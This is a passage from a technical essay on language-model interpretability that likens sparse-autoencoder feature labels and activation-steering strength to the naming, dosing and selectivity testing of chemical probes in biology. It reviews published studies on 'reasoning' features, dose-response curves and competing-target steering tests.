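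The steering check can confirm a false label too. Suppose a feature detects the word "wait", which is common in texts where a model reconsiders its answer. Someone labels the feature "reflection" and turns it up. The model writes "wait" more often and may reconsider its answer after writing it. The label seems to pass the check, but the feature represents only a word. Testing at a single steering strength is another weakness, because Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found features whose effect no longer matched their label at other strengths.

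### The "reasoning" features

The "wait" example comes from *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether "reasoning" is an accurate label for the features that other researchers' methods would give it to. Those methods compare texts in which a model or person works through a problem step by step with texts that contain no such working. Features that activate much more on the step-by-step texts become candidates for the label.

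Ma and colleagues chose their candidate features in the same way. They compared ordinary web text with worked solutions from two collections, one of hard mathematics problems and one of general questions. They ranked features by Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and kept the top 100 in each of 22 configurations. The configurations varied in model, layer, collection and, in two cases, ranking method.

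The comparison is flawed because worked solutions differ from web text in vocabulary and style as well as in reasoning. Xu and Sun's "Kantian" prompts similarly differed from their neutral ones in more than their Kantian content. The flaw appears to matter, because in the Gemma-3 models, the top 100 features from the mathematics collection and the top 100 from the general questions had only 11 to 32 features in common. If these were features for reasoning in general, the two lists should have overlapped far more.

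To test the candidates, Ma and colleagues found the tokens that activated each feature most and inserted a few of them into web text, typically three tokens in a passage of 64. They tried eight ways of inserting the tokens and counted the one with the largest effect. If a feature represents reasoning, a few stray words shouldn't activate it. Between 45% and 90% of candidates activated more strongly after the insertion in the 14 main configurations, and between 43% and 96% did in the other eight configurations.

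Those percentages include small effects, down to a $d$ of 0.2. Across the 1,400 candidates in the main configurations, 44% showed a large effect ($d$ of at least 0.8), 30% a small or medium one, and 26% hardly any. The inserted words also didn't always reproduce the full response to reasoning. In one layer of Gemma-3-12B, they raised the average activation from 417 to 550, almost the 558 that real worked solutions produced. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 for the worked solutions. So a few very active features probably dominate the average, and for many others the words explain only part of the response.

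The candidates that had resisted the insertions got a harder test. Ma and colleagues gave another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, a feature's strongest examples and asked it to guess what the feature detects. Gemini then wrote two kinds of text to prove the "reasoning" label wrong:

- Texts without reasoning that fit its guess. These counted if they activated the feature at more than half its maximum on the worked solutions.
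- Paraphrases of the worked solutions that kept the meaning. These counted if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum.

Ma and colleagues tested 248 features from the main configurations, giving Gemini up to ten rounds per feature and letting it stop after three successes of each kind. None of these features kept the "reasoning" label, nor did any of the 117 they tested in three other models.

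One of these features activated strongly on a worked solution about dividing four bananas between two friends. It also activated on instructions for assembling a bookshelf, where the narrator has to work out which board goes at the bottom. When Gemini rewrote the banana problem without "I should" and "I'll", the feature stopped activating, although the text still included the division. Gemini concluded that the feature detects a narrator announcing their next steps.

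That is a better label than "reasoning", but the test is open to dispute. Working out which board goes at the bottom is arguably practical reasoning. Some of the paraphrases also changed more than the wording. One replaced a passage that planned how to approach the ethics of AI with a sentence stating a conclusion, which removed the steps as well. Gemini also gave the final verdict on features it was being used to discredit, and it could make up to 50 attempts of each kind to find three that worked. It would help to run the same test on a feature with an uncontroversial label, such as one for Arabic text.

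Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma-3-12B with the top three candidate features and tested it on two sets of hard questions. They describe the results as minimal changes or falls in accuracy, which understates the falls. Steering with one feature cut accuracy from 37.9% to 13.6% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Guessing would score about 25%, so the steered model was probably failing to give usable answers. Ma and colleagues used only one steering strength, twice the feature's maximum activation, and steering strong enough to break the model reveals little about what the feature does at normal levels.

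The main finding holds despite these objections. Most of the candidates respond to particular words, and the label "reasoning" was too generous for the others that Ma and colleagues examined. They acknowledge that a model could still represent reasoning across many features at once, or in a feature that mixes it with a verbal cue, and that their tests would detect neither.

### Why sparsity may favour simple cues

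Ma and colleagues suspect that the sparsity penalty in SAE training helps to produce this result. Their argument starts from a simplified activation for a reasoning text,

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g .$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and $a$ is its strength. The random vector $g$ represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, such as phrasing and the order of steps. It spreads evenly over $k-1$ other directions and has an expected squared length of 1, so $b$ sets the overall strength of this part.

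Now give the SAE a perfect dictionary, with one direction for the cue and one for each of the others, all at right angles. Minimising the squared error plus $\lambda \sum_j |z_j|$ then has a simple solution: every coefficient shrinks towards zero by $\lambda/2$, and any coefficient smaller than that becomes exactly zero. The cue keeps

$$z_1 = \max(a - \lambda/2,\ 0).$$

The rest of the activation is divided into $k-1$ small pieces, each with a typical size of $b/\sqrt{k-1}$. With enough directions, nearly every piece falls below the cut. Ma and colleagues prove that the expected energy (squared length) that survives is at most

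$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b},$$

which shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows.

Suppose the cue and the varying part are equally strong, with $a = b = 1$, and $\lambda = 0.5$. The cue keeps 56% of its energy. The varying part keeps about 42% if it spreads over 4 directions, but only about 0.2% if it spreads over 100. In the second case, the SAE records the word "wait" and almost none of the reasoning that came with it, even though its dictionary has a direction for every part.

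Ma and colleagues offer this argument only as a reason to expect the problem. A real SAE learns its dictionary during training, its directions overlap, and reasoning is unlikely to vary evenly in all directions. If many pieces of reasoning shared some structure, a trained SAE could learn a separate direction for it. The argument still explains how a dictionary could reconstruct activations well but contain no feature for the behaviour a researcher was looking for.

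### What activates a feature and what it does

A label that correctly describes what activates a feature may not predict the effect of steering with it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured what activates a feature separately from how it affects the output. They first multiplied the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into scores for the next token. This gave a list $\ell$ of the 20 tokens that the feature would promote most if no later computation changed its effect.

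The input score compares this list with $T$, the set of tokens that activate the feature most:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|} .$$

For the output score, they gave the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and turned the feature up sharply. They then took the listed token that the model ranked highest and calculated

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p ,$$

where $p$ is that token's probability, $r$ its rank among all possible next tokens, and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the increase in $P$ caused by the steering.

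In two Gemma-2 models, few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third tended to have the reverse. One feature in layer 8 activated on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering with it had no recognisable effect, but strong steering made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and it made the model write about hair.

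The "school" example shows why a feature's effect can differ from what activates it. A language model predicts the next token, so a feature that detects "primary" is useful mainly for predicting the words that tend to follow. The SAE's training doesn't tie a feature's activation to its effect either. The SAE learns to reconstruct activations at one layer, but the effect depends on what all the later layers do with the feature's direction.

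*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives another example, a feature that activates on sentences about business competition and promotes the word "war", as in "trade war" or "bidding war". A label that mentioned only the competition or only the word "war" would be misleading. The researchers compared labels written from activating texts with labels written from the tokens a feature promotes. To test how well a label described a feature's effect on output, they gave a language model the label and three sets of steered text, only one of them produced with that feature, and asked it to find the match. Labels written from activating texts were generally worse at this, but better at predicting what activates the feature. Labels that combined both sources did best on both tests.

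Some features may have no single effect to describe. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed each feature from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. Among features involved in recalling which country a city is in, taken from three kinds of SAE, 10,632 had enough data, and only 25 of these changed the scores in one consistent direction. Features involved in copying a word from earlier in the prompt, or in similar tasks, were mostly even less consistent. This makes sense because a feature that helps with copying has to promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Such features still matter, since removing nine of them together cut the model's accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%. But steering with one of them on a single prompt would show only its effect on that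 prompt.

A feature's activation and its effect sometimes agree. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) compared the two in a driving model. The researchers edited camera images to turn a green light red or add a stop sign or a pedestrian, and picked the features that responded most to the edits. Features that became more active after the edit also tended to make the car brake harder when the researchers turned them up directly.

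The best evidence for trusting labels comes from *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), which replaced the language model's guesses with human judgements. Jørgensen and Hansen took posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums where users tag their own posts, and looked for features whose activation matched a tag such as "baseball". They then steered with these features on AxBench, a benchmark on which a language model grades whether the steered text is fluent, follows the instruction and includes the concept. On several forums, the features did about as well as LoRA, a light form of retraining. Jørgensen and Hansen had also filtered the features by Arad and colleagues' output score. To their surprise, the features they found steered almost as well without this filter, so matching tags to activations was enough to find features that steer towards the tag.

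This was a favourable setting. The experiment used only the 50 best matches per forum from a dictionary of about 131,000 features, with the steering strength chosen separately for each. The labels were also topics, and a baseball feature activates on text about baseball and should produce such text when steered. Reasoning is a process, which the text may not reveal. A label written from activating texts is therefore more believable for "baseball" than for "reasoning", "honesty" or "deception".

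### What a compound's name rests on

Feature labels spread much as compound names do. Neuronpedia, a public website, lists features with ready-made labels, and researchers pick features from it as biologists pick inhibitors from a catalogue. A label based on a few dozen snippets can stick to a feature, as "AMPK inhibitor" stuck to compound C.

A wrong label can also make a good tool look bad, much as iniparib's failure cast doubt on PARP as a target. In 2025 Wu and colleagues, who created AxBench, reported that even simple methods steer better than SAEs. They had chosen their features by the labels on Neuronpedia, and SAE steering scored 0.191 for one layer of Gemma-2-9B. Arad and colleagues got 0.546 by keeping only features with high output scores. Better selection accounts for only part of that gain, because their unfiltered features already scored 0.293. Simply asking the model to include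 the concept still scored higher than either, at 1.075. But SAEs seemed to fail partly because the wrong features had been picked.

People often label a feature "reasoning" because it tends to activate on a certain kind of text. This is a correlation, and nobody may have shown that the feature acts on reasoning at all. Compound C differs in this respect, since Zhou and colleagues had measured its inhibition of AMPK. DZNep is a closer match, because biologists called it an EZH2 inhibitor without showing that it binds EZH2.

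Researchers also use the same feature in two ways. Reading its activation is like using an imaging reagent, and steering with it is like using a chemical probe. They usually label the feature based on its activations and then assume the label holds for steering, but a dye that stains a protein doesn't necessarily block it.

Features have the advantage of being easy to check. Arad and colleagues' output score takes a single run of the model on a short prompt, so researchers have little excuse for steering with a feature whose effects nobody has tested.

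### Features as sources of hypotheses

A label that fails as a causal claim can still be a good lead. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known* that the disappointing results for SAEs come from tasks where the researcher already knows the concept, such as detecting whether a text mentions basketball players or making a model more flattering. Other tools are usually better for those tasks. SAEs do well when the researcher doesn't yet know which concepts matter and needs a list of candidates.

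In one example, researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of news headlines, picked the features that best predicted how many readers engaged with each headline, and had a language model label those features. Each label became a hypothesis, for instance that headlines about a certain subject attract more readers. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than several others, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

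A wrong label does limited damage here because the researcher tests the hypothesis next, by marking which headlines actually contain the concept and checking whether those get more readers. If the label misdescribed the feature, the hypothesis will probably fail, and the researcher will have wasted some effort. A steering experiment doesn't include this test, so an error in the label carries over into the conclusion.

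The defence is weaker when the hypothesis is about the model itself. Peng and colleagues' other main example is a model writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". As soon as that line ended, a feature for "rabbit" became active, which suggested that the model had already planned the end of the next line. Researchers backed this up by intervening on the model, which is much better than relying on the label. But interventions can have off-target effects of their own, so this check isn't as independent as counting readers.

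Ma and colleagues also want to keep SAEs, and recommend treating every label derived by contrasting two sets of texts as a hypothesis. One way to test such a label without steering is to paraphrase the text, as they did, keeping the supposed cause but removing the familiar wording, and check whether the feature still activates. This can show that a label is wrong about what the feature detects, but finding out what the feature does still requires an intervention.

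## Dose: how strength changes what a tool acts on

Biologists choose a compound's concentration, and interpretability researchers choose a steering strength. This choice can change what the tool acts on as well as the size of the result. A compound that acts on one protein at a low concentration can act on hundreds at a high one.

### Why selective compounds stop being selective

The occupancy formula $\theta = C/(C+K_d)$ explains most of how dose changes what a compound acts on. A compound with a $K_d$ of 10 nanomolar for its target and 300 nanomolar for an off-target protein has the 30-fold selectivity that chemists ask for.

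| Concentration | Target occupied | Off-target protein occupied | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nanomolar | 9% | 0.3% | 27 |
| 100 nanomolar | 91% | 25% | 3.6 |
| 1 micromolar | 99% | 77% | 1.3 |
| 10 micromolar | 99.9% | 97% | 1.03 |

At very low concentrations both occupancies rise in proportion to $C$, so their ratio stays close to 30. By 100 nanomolar the target is nearly full, so going from there to 1 micromolar adds only 8 percentage points of occupancy on the target, compared with 52 on the off-target protein. A new effect in that range probably comes from the off-target protein, unless the cell can function with less than a tenth of the target's normal activity.

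The gap between the two occupancies is widest at $\sqrt{10 \times 300}$, or about 55 nanomolar, where the compound occupies 85% of the target and 15% of the off-target protein. The widest gap is the same for every compound with 30-fold selectivity. A more potent compound reaches it at a lower concentration, so greater potency helps only if biologists lower the dose.

Researchers have measured this loss of selectivity in living human T cells (*A Probe-Based Target Engagement Assay for Kinases in Live Cells*). They gave the cells a compound that attaches to kinases, at concentrations from 80 picomolar to 30 micromolar, then pulled out the proteins it had attached to. The signal from kinases stopped rising at 1.2 micromolar, while the signal from other proteins kept rising up to 6 micromolar. Both signals fell at higher concentrations, which the occupancy formula does not predict.

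*Dual-Probe Activity-Based Protein Profiling Reveals Site-Specific Differences in Protein Binding* tested two compounds aimed at EGFR, a growth-signal receptor that some cancer drugs block. The researchers could detect one on EGFR at 1 nanomolar. At 10 micromolar, they counted 613 binding sites for that compound and 476 for the other. Some approved drugs also lose selectivity at this concentration. Blagg and Workman cite a study in which four drug companies tested marketed drugs at 10 micromolar against proteins linked to side effects. About 30% of the drugs inhibited more than 5% of those proteins by over half.

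*Expanding Chemical Probe Space* therefore asks chemists to recommend a concentration range for their compound and to show that it does not affect potential off-target proteins within that range. Even experts can disagree about the range. For UNC1999, a chemical probe for EZH2, Sterling and colleagues found one recommended maximum of 400 nanomolar and another of 3 micromolar. Of 49 papers that used it in cells, 5 mostly stayed below the lower limit and 18 stayed within the higher one. A large gap between the dose that blocks the target and the dose that produces the effect is a warning sign, as it was for TH588.

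### What happens as steering gets stronger

At low strengths, steering behaves like the top row of the table. Suppose the model represents the target variable along $w_t$ and an off-target variable along $w_o$. Each changes in proportion to its overlap with $d$, so the ratio of the two changes is

$$\frac{\alpha\,(w_t \cdot d)}{\alpha\,(w_o \cdot d)} = \frac{w_t \cdot d}{w_o \cdot d} .$$

As long as the model's behaviour responds in proportion to the strength of the change along a direction, lowering that strength shrinks the wanted and unwanted effects by the same factor and does not make the direction more selective.

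The off-target term is often large enough to matter. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering towards each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models, and found widespread side effects, many of them asymmetric. Steering towards behaviour A could increase B while steering towards B reduced A. If responses were proportional to steering strength and the model read each behaviour along the same direction that researchers steer with, both effects would have the same sign, because $d_A \cdot d_B$ equals $d_B \cdot d_A$, so at least one of those assumptions must be false.

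Raising the strength makes a tool less selective once the wanted effect is near its maximum. Suppose a model shows a wanted behaviour in 10% of its answers and an unwanted one in 1%. Each unit of steering strength adds 1 to the log-odds of the wanted behaviour (the natural logarithm of the probability that it appears divided by the probability that it doesn't) and 0.3 to the log-odds of the unwanted one. At a strength of 4, the wanted behaviour appears in 86% of answers and the unwanted one in 3%. At a strength of 20, the figures are almost 100% and 80%, even though the overlaps between the directions have not changed.

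Real models also depart from this picture because their internal responses flatten. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave two models pairs of opposite answers to the same question, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. They measured preference as the log-odds of one answer over the other, and utility by how much probability the model gave to either answer at all. Preference rose in a nearly straight line at small steering strengths, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions. Log-odds have no upper limit, so the levelling off cannot just be a probability reaching 100%.

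Xu and colleagues suggest this happens because strong steering pushes activations out of the range the model learned to handle in training. Their equations fit the curves well, but other explanations might too. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) offers some independent support. In four settings, steering in a straight line produced outputs unlike the model's usual ones, while steering along a curved path through its ordinary activations kept outputs closer to normal.

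There is still a good reason to steer gently. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly. They proved that steering raises its average prediction error, for small $\alpha$, by

$$\Delta \mathrm{CE}(\alpha) \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\sum_j \pi_j\,\mathrm{Var}_j(M) .$$

Here $\pi_j$ is how often context $j$ occurs, and $M$ measures how much more likely a token is in texts with the concept than in texts without it. A variance cannot be negative, so steering in either direction does harm. The harm grows with the square of the strength, while the wanted effect at first grows in proportion to it. Halving a small strength therefore halves the wanted effect and quarters the harm. In experiments on eleven language models, error followed the same U shape around zero strength.

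At the other extreme, the prompt no longer has any effect. Transformers rescale their activations to a standard size before producing output, so a large enough steering vector outweighs everything else. Between the extremes, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that with increasing strength, most words related to the concept become more likely and then less likely, as a few others take over. Someone who counts only one word could report a rise or a fall, depending on the strength.

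Stronger steering can also introduce effects that are absent at lower strengths. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5 models steered towards an emotion began to produce Chinese words for it once the strength reached 0.03, six times what the researchers considered a safe starting point.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) made the idea of a safe range well known. It steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features at strengths from −20 to 20. Scores on a general knowledge test held up between −5 and 5, a range the researchers called the "sweet spot", and dropped sharply outside it. To their surprise, the range was the same for all 29 features. Staying within it preserved the model's knowledge but did not make the features selective. Turning up a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" within the range raised the model's gender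 bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%.

Later results cast doubt on whether one range of steering strengths can work across features without harming performance. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) found that feature steering substantially damaged performance even when it controlled the intended behaviour. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) found that features differ in sensitivity, so a single strength turned some answers to gibberish and steered others too weakly.

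In the same experiments, Llama-3.3-70B sometimes drifted off topic under steering and then corrected itself. This effect had a narrow dose range. It was most common slightly below a threshold strength set for each feature, and even there it happened in only 1% of answers, so a researcher who tested only one strength could easily have missed it.

### The steering grid

The usual check on a feature label uses a single strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen instead varied the strength, and at each strength compared the feature alone, several features together, and random directions. They tested small Qwen, Gemma and Llama models on both open questions ("what fascinates you?") and unrelated tasks, such as writing a recipe for tomato soup.

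One Qwen feature was labeled "AI self-disclaimer", after statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen asked the model eight questions about its identity and collected 12 answers to each question at every steering strength. Without steering, 87.5% of the answers contained a disclaimer. Turning the feature down to −1,000 cut this to 3%, as expected from the label. Turning it up also reduced the share, to 34% at +500 and zero at +1,000, although the label implied that it would stay high. Instead of giving disclaimers, the model described itself as deep in contemplation.

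Much of this text was damaged. At +500, only 12 of the 96 answers had varied wording and no repeated five-word phrases, compared with 89 without steering. Part of the result also has a simpler explanation, which is that the first label may have been a poor description of the texts that activated the feature most. When two language models wrote new labels from those texts, both described introspective reflection, which fits a contemplative voice well, and neither mentioned disclaimers.

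The Gemma result is cleaner. Turning a similar feature down to −200 reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97% to 61% and raised the share written as a collective "we" from 6% to 100%, while the text stayed about as varied as normal. Turning down a disclaimer feature should reduce disclaimers, so only the "we" is unexpected, and the label looks incomplete rather than wrong.

With one of two other Qwen features, philosophical vocabulary went from 0% of answers at the lowest strength to 99% at +500. With the other, it rose and then fell to 1%, but 89% of those answers were word loops or nonsense. A downward turn in the curve may therefore show the model breaking down rather than another change of voice. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen features and found no further coherent change of voice. They think Qwen breaks down before it reaches the strengths where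 one might appear, so nobody yet knows how common these changes are.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen next turned down three Qwen features together: the disclaimer feature, one for philosophy of mind and one for wonder. At −500, turning down any one of them alone left the recipes intact, but turning down all three gave recipes with normal headings and meaningless content, including one titled "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY". They conclude that the model can write sensible content without any single one of these features but needs at least some of them.

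But three features at −500 are a larger dose than one feature at −500. The three directions, each of length 1, add up to a vector of length 1.91, so their combined disturbance was close to that of a single feature at −1,000. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore compared conditions that changed the length and angle of the activations by about the same amount, and counted the answers that contained invented codes or similar placeholders.

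| Condition on Qwen | Answers with placeholders |
|---|---|
| The three features together | 7 of 72 |
| The philosophy feature alone | 1 of 90 |
| 50 random directions | 6 of 2,400 |

They also tried five other sets of three features, matched for the size of the added vector, and found no placeholders in 360 answers. Placeholders therefore depend on the directions, not only on the size of the disturbance. The random directions also did harm, reducing the variety of the model's wording by about a third.

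On Llama, the larger dose explains more of the damage. Turning down three features at −10 each damaged 21% of answers to the unrelated tasks, while turning down one feature at −10 damaged none. Turning down the single feature at −17.9, which matches the total disturbance from all three, damaged 12.5%. With 24 answers in each of the matched conditions, the difference between 12.5% and 21% is too small to show that the combination matters.

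The standard detector for damaged answers flags any that are very short, repeat a word at least six times in a row, or contain a long run of one character. It flagged nothing when Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen turned up the three Qwen features together on the unrelated tasks, although variety of wording had fallen to about a third of normal and every answer failed their stricter check. Another common test measures how predictable the text is to the unsteered model, but repetitive text scores well on it because repeated phrases are easy to predict. Researchers who use either test to find the highest safe strength will probably set it too high.

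### Potency and efficacy in chats and agents

A single strength also cannot separate potency from efficacy. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, looked at what happens when researchers choose a strength in ordinary chat and then apply it to a model working as an agent, which uses tools over several steps. Pinto measured eight pairs of dose–response curves on six models, with one curve from each setting, and compared their EC50s. Two pairs failed a validity check. These are the other six:

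| Model | EC50 in chat | EC50 as agent | Agent ÷ chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.8 | 5.9 | 1.21 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, first experiment | 17.0 | 6.2 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, second experiment | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2,320 | 1,434 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.99 |

In four of the pairs, steering was clearly more potent in the agent setting. The difference for Qwen2.5-3B is too small to distinguish from zero. Llama is the only model that needed a higher dose as an agent, and that result becomes uncertain when Pinto excludes the strengths above the validity limit. Llama's drop in potency therefore needs repeating on other models.

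The fitted maximum effects were nearly equal in the two settings, so the measured difference was mostly in potency. Pinto does not conclude that efficacy was equal. Both curves may have reached the limit of what the test could measure.

Researchers usually summarise such a comparison with one number, the effect in the agent divided by the effect in chat at a chosen strength. Pinto calculated this ratio at each strength tested for five of the pairs, and in all five it was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. In the second Qwen2.5-7B experiment it ranged from 10.05 to 0.84. Depending on the strength chosen, the same data could have supported a claim that steering has ten times as much effect in agents as in chat, or that it has less.

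The ratio of the agent effect to the chat effect falls below 1 when the two curves cross. Suppose the effect at strength $\alpha$ is $\alpha^h/(\alpha^h + E^h)$, where $E$ is the EC50 and $h$ sets the steepness, so both curves have the same maximum. Let the chat curve have $E = 10$ and $h = 4$, and the agent curve $E = 6$ and $h = 2$. At a strength of 3, the effect is 20% in the agent and under 1% in chat, a ratio of about 25. At a strength of 20, it is 92% in the agent and 94% in chat, a ratio just below 1. If the curves differed only in EC50, the ratio would approach 1 without crossing it, but Pinto found that the curves also differed in shape in at least three of the five pairs.

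The ratio can also be close to 1 when a model behaves differently as an agent. The EC50s of Llama and Qwen2.5-7B moved in opposite directions, yet the ratio was 1.00 for Llama at one strength and 1.04 for Qwen2.5-7B at another.

Measuring a whole curve can still mislead. In one rejected pair from OLMo-2-7B, the effect in the agent setting climbed almost to its maximum at a strength of 30 and vanished at 43, where hardly any of the output was still coherent. The fitting program treated the collapse as part of the curve and put the agent's EC50 20 units higher than in chat. Reading off where the measured responses crossed the halfway point gave a value 3.6 units lower. Researchers need to check the quality of the text at every strength before they fit a curve to the behaviour.

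### The missing unit of dose

Dose–response curves are much easier to produce in a model than in cells, so time and expense are rarely good reasons to test a feature at only one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ran all their experiments on a laptop, and a sweep of about 600 answers took roughly half an hour. The model also returns to its original state once the researcher removes the vector, so each test starts from the same state.

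Steering strengths are harder to compare than chemical concentrations. A concentration of 1 micromolar is the same in every laboratory, even if the amount that reaches a protein depends on how well the compound enters the cell. A steering strength of 5 can be large for one model and small for another, depending on the typical length of the model's activations. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore used strengths up to 1,000 on Qwen, 400 on Gemma and 10 on Llama, whose activations had typical lengths of about 1,577, 772 and 35.

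Dividing the strength by the typical length of the activations makes doses more comparable across models, but only partly. In Pinto's six valid pairs, the largest EC50 in chat was 479 times the smallest, and dividing by activation length reduced this ratio to about 22. Without Gemma-3-12B, the reduced ratio would have been 2.7, so the correction works well for some models and badly for at least one. In the steering grid, directions that disturbed the activations equally still did different kinds of damage.

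For SAE features, researchers can also state the strength relative to the feature's own activations, as Ma and colleagues did by steering at twice a feature's maximum activation. But the unit then differs from feature to feature.

A recommended maximum strength therefore applies to one direction at one layer of one model, and perhaps only in the setting where it was measured. Ratios between two points on the same curve are easier to compare because the units cancel. Pharmacologists divide the dose of a drug that causes harm by the dose that works, and call the result the therapeutic index. Interpretability researchers could divide the strength at which text starts to break down by the EC50 for the behaviour. A value close to 1 would suggest that the behaviour changed only as the text was breaking down.

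## Selectivity: testing a tool against its nearest neighbours

Lowering the dose helps only if a tool acts more strongly on its target than on other things. Chemists check this by testing a compound on many proteins. Interpretability researchers have begun to run similar tests, and the most demanding one compares a steering direction with another built the same way for a competing concept.

### How chemists score selectivity

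Chemists usually test a compound first against a panel of proteins from the target's own family, which for a kinase inhibitor can mean a hundred or more other kinases. They also test it against a broader panel of unrelated proteins, which can reveal unexpected binding, such as LY294002's binding to the BET proteins.

A selectivity score condenses a panel into one number. A simple version is the share of proteins that the compound inhibits by more than half at a fixed concentration:

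$$S = \frac{\text{proteins inhibited by more than half}}{\text{proteins tested}} .$$

Suppose a compound is tested against a panel of 100 kinases. It has a $K_d$ of 10 nanomolar for its target, 300 nanomolar for three related kinases and 3 micromolar for ten others, and it does not bind the remaining 86. If occupying a kinase is enough to inhibit it, the compound scores 1% at 100 nanomolar, 4% at 1 micromolar and 14% at 10 micromolar. A score is therefore hard to interpret without the concentration at which it was measured.

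The score also depends on which proteins are in the panel. Adding 100 proteins that the compound was unlikely to bind would halve the score without making the compound more selective. And a percentage doesn't identify the off-target proteins, such as PHK and RSK1 for BAY-3827, which a biologist needs to know to rule them out.

Chemists test the target's close relatives first because these proteins have similar pockets and tend to do similar jobs in the cell. Blocking the wrong one can therefore produce the effect that the biologist expected from blocking the target. Finding that a probe doesn't affect distant proteins is much weaker evidence that it is selective.

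### The competing-target test

Steering directions don't come in families, but a researcher can build a close neighbour for one by applying the same method to a rival concept. Xu and Sun did this with Kantian and utilitarian vectors in Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. They built these from 64 moral dilemmas and tested them on new ones.

Another language model gave every answer a Kantian score and a utilitarian score. For both, it awarded up to two points each for the moral standard used, its application to the case and its support for the conclusion, then divided the total by six to get a score between 0 and 1.

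In one dilemma, a teacher suspects a student of cheating and can either follow school policy or falsify evidence. Without steering, OLMo chose the policy, cited fairness and possible harm to an innocent student, and scored 0.83 for both Kantian deontology and utilitarianism. When the prompt asked for Kantian deontology, the Kantian score rose to 1 and the utilitarian score fell to 0. With either steering vector, both scores stayed at 0.83 and the answer barely changed.

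Xu and Sun measured the difference between the vectors with a quantity they call specificity. For a target framework $t$ and its competitor $\bar t$, it is

$$\mathrm{Spec}(t) = Y_t(v_t) - Y_t(v_{\bar t}) ,$$

where $Y_t(v)$ is the score for framework $t$ when the researchers steer with vector $v$. Anything that both vectors do equally, such as making the model talk more about ethics, cancels out. It would not cancel in a comparison with a random direction, which lacks the shared effect.

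They then averaged the specificities of the two frameworks, because one vector may simply be stronger than the other. Suppose the Kantian vector raises both scores by 0.2 and the utilitarian vector raises both by 0.1. The specificity is +0.1 for the Kantian target, which alone would make the Kantian vector look selective, and −0.1 for the utilitarian target. The average is correctly zero, since neither vector favours its own framework.

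Xu and Sun wanted to show that the difference was too small to matter, so they used an equivalence test, the kind that drug regulators use to decide whether a generic medicine matches the original. A non-significant result in an ordinary test would not have shown this, because a small or noisy experiment can miss a real difference. They set a margin of 1/12 (about 0.083), half the value of one rubric point. They counted a pair of vectors as below the margin if the upper end of its one-sided 95% confidence interval was under 1/12 and a second statistical test agreed.

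Prompting served as the positive control. If written instructions had failed to separate the two frameworks, the fault might have lain with the scoring. These are the results over 32 held-out dilemmas, with vectors made by averaging differences and applied at the larger of two strengths:

| Model | Specificity of prompting | Specificity of steering | Upper bound for steering | Vector pairs giving identical answers |
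|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.021 | 0.035 | 5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.92 | 0.012 | 0.028 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.012 | 33% |

No humans checked the scoring, and when Xu and Sun had a second language model rescore some answers, its Kantian scores correlated with the first model's at only 0.22 to 0.34. But the two models put every configuration they both scored on the same side of the margin. The identical answers don't depend on scoring, because two vectors that produce the same text word for word have the same effect on it.

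A more serious objection is that the vectors did very little at these strengths. Even the larger strength was only a sixth to a half of the length of the average difference between framework and neutral prompts. No vector raised its own framework's score on the held-out dilemmas enough to pass the researchers' test of usefulness. In Qwen, most of the identical answers also matched the unsteered one. A chemist who tested a compound at a dose too low to inhibit anything would also find no difference between the target and its relatives.

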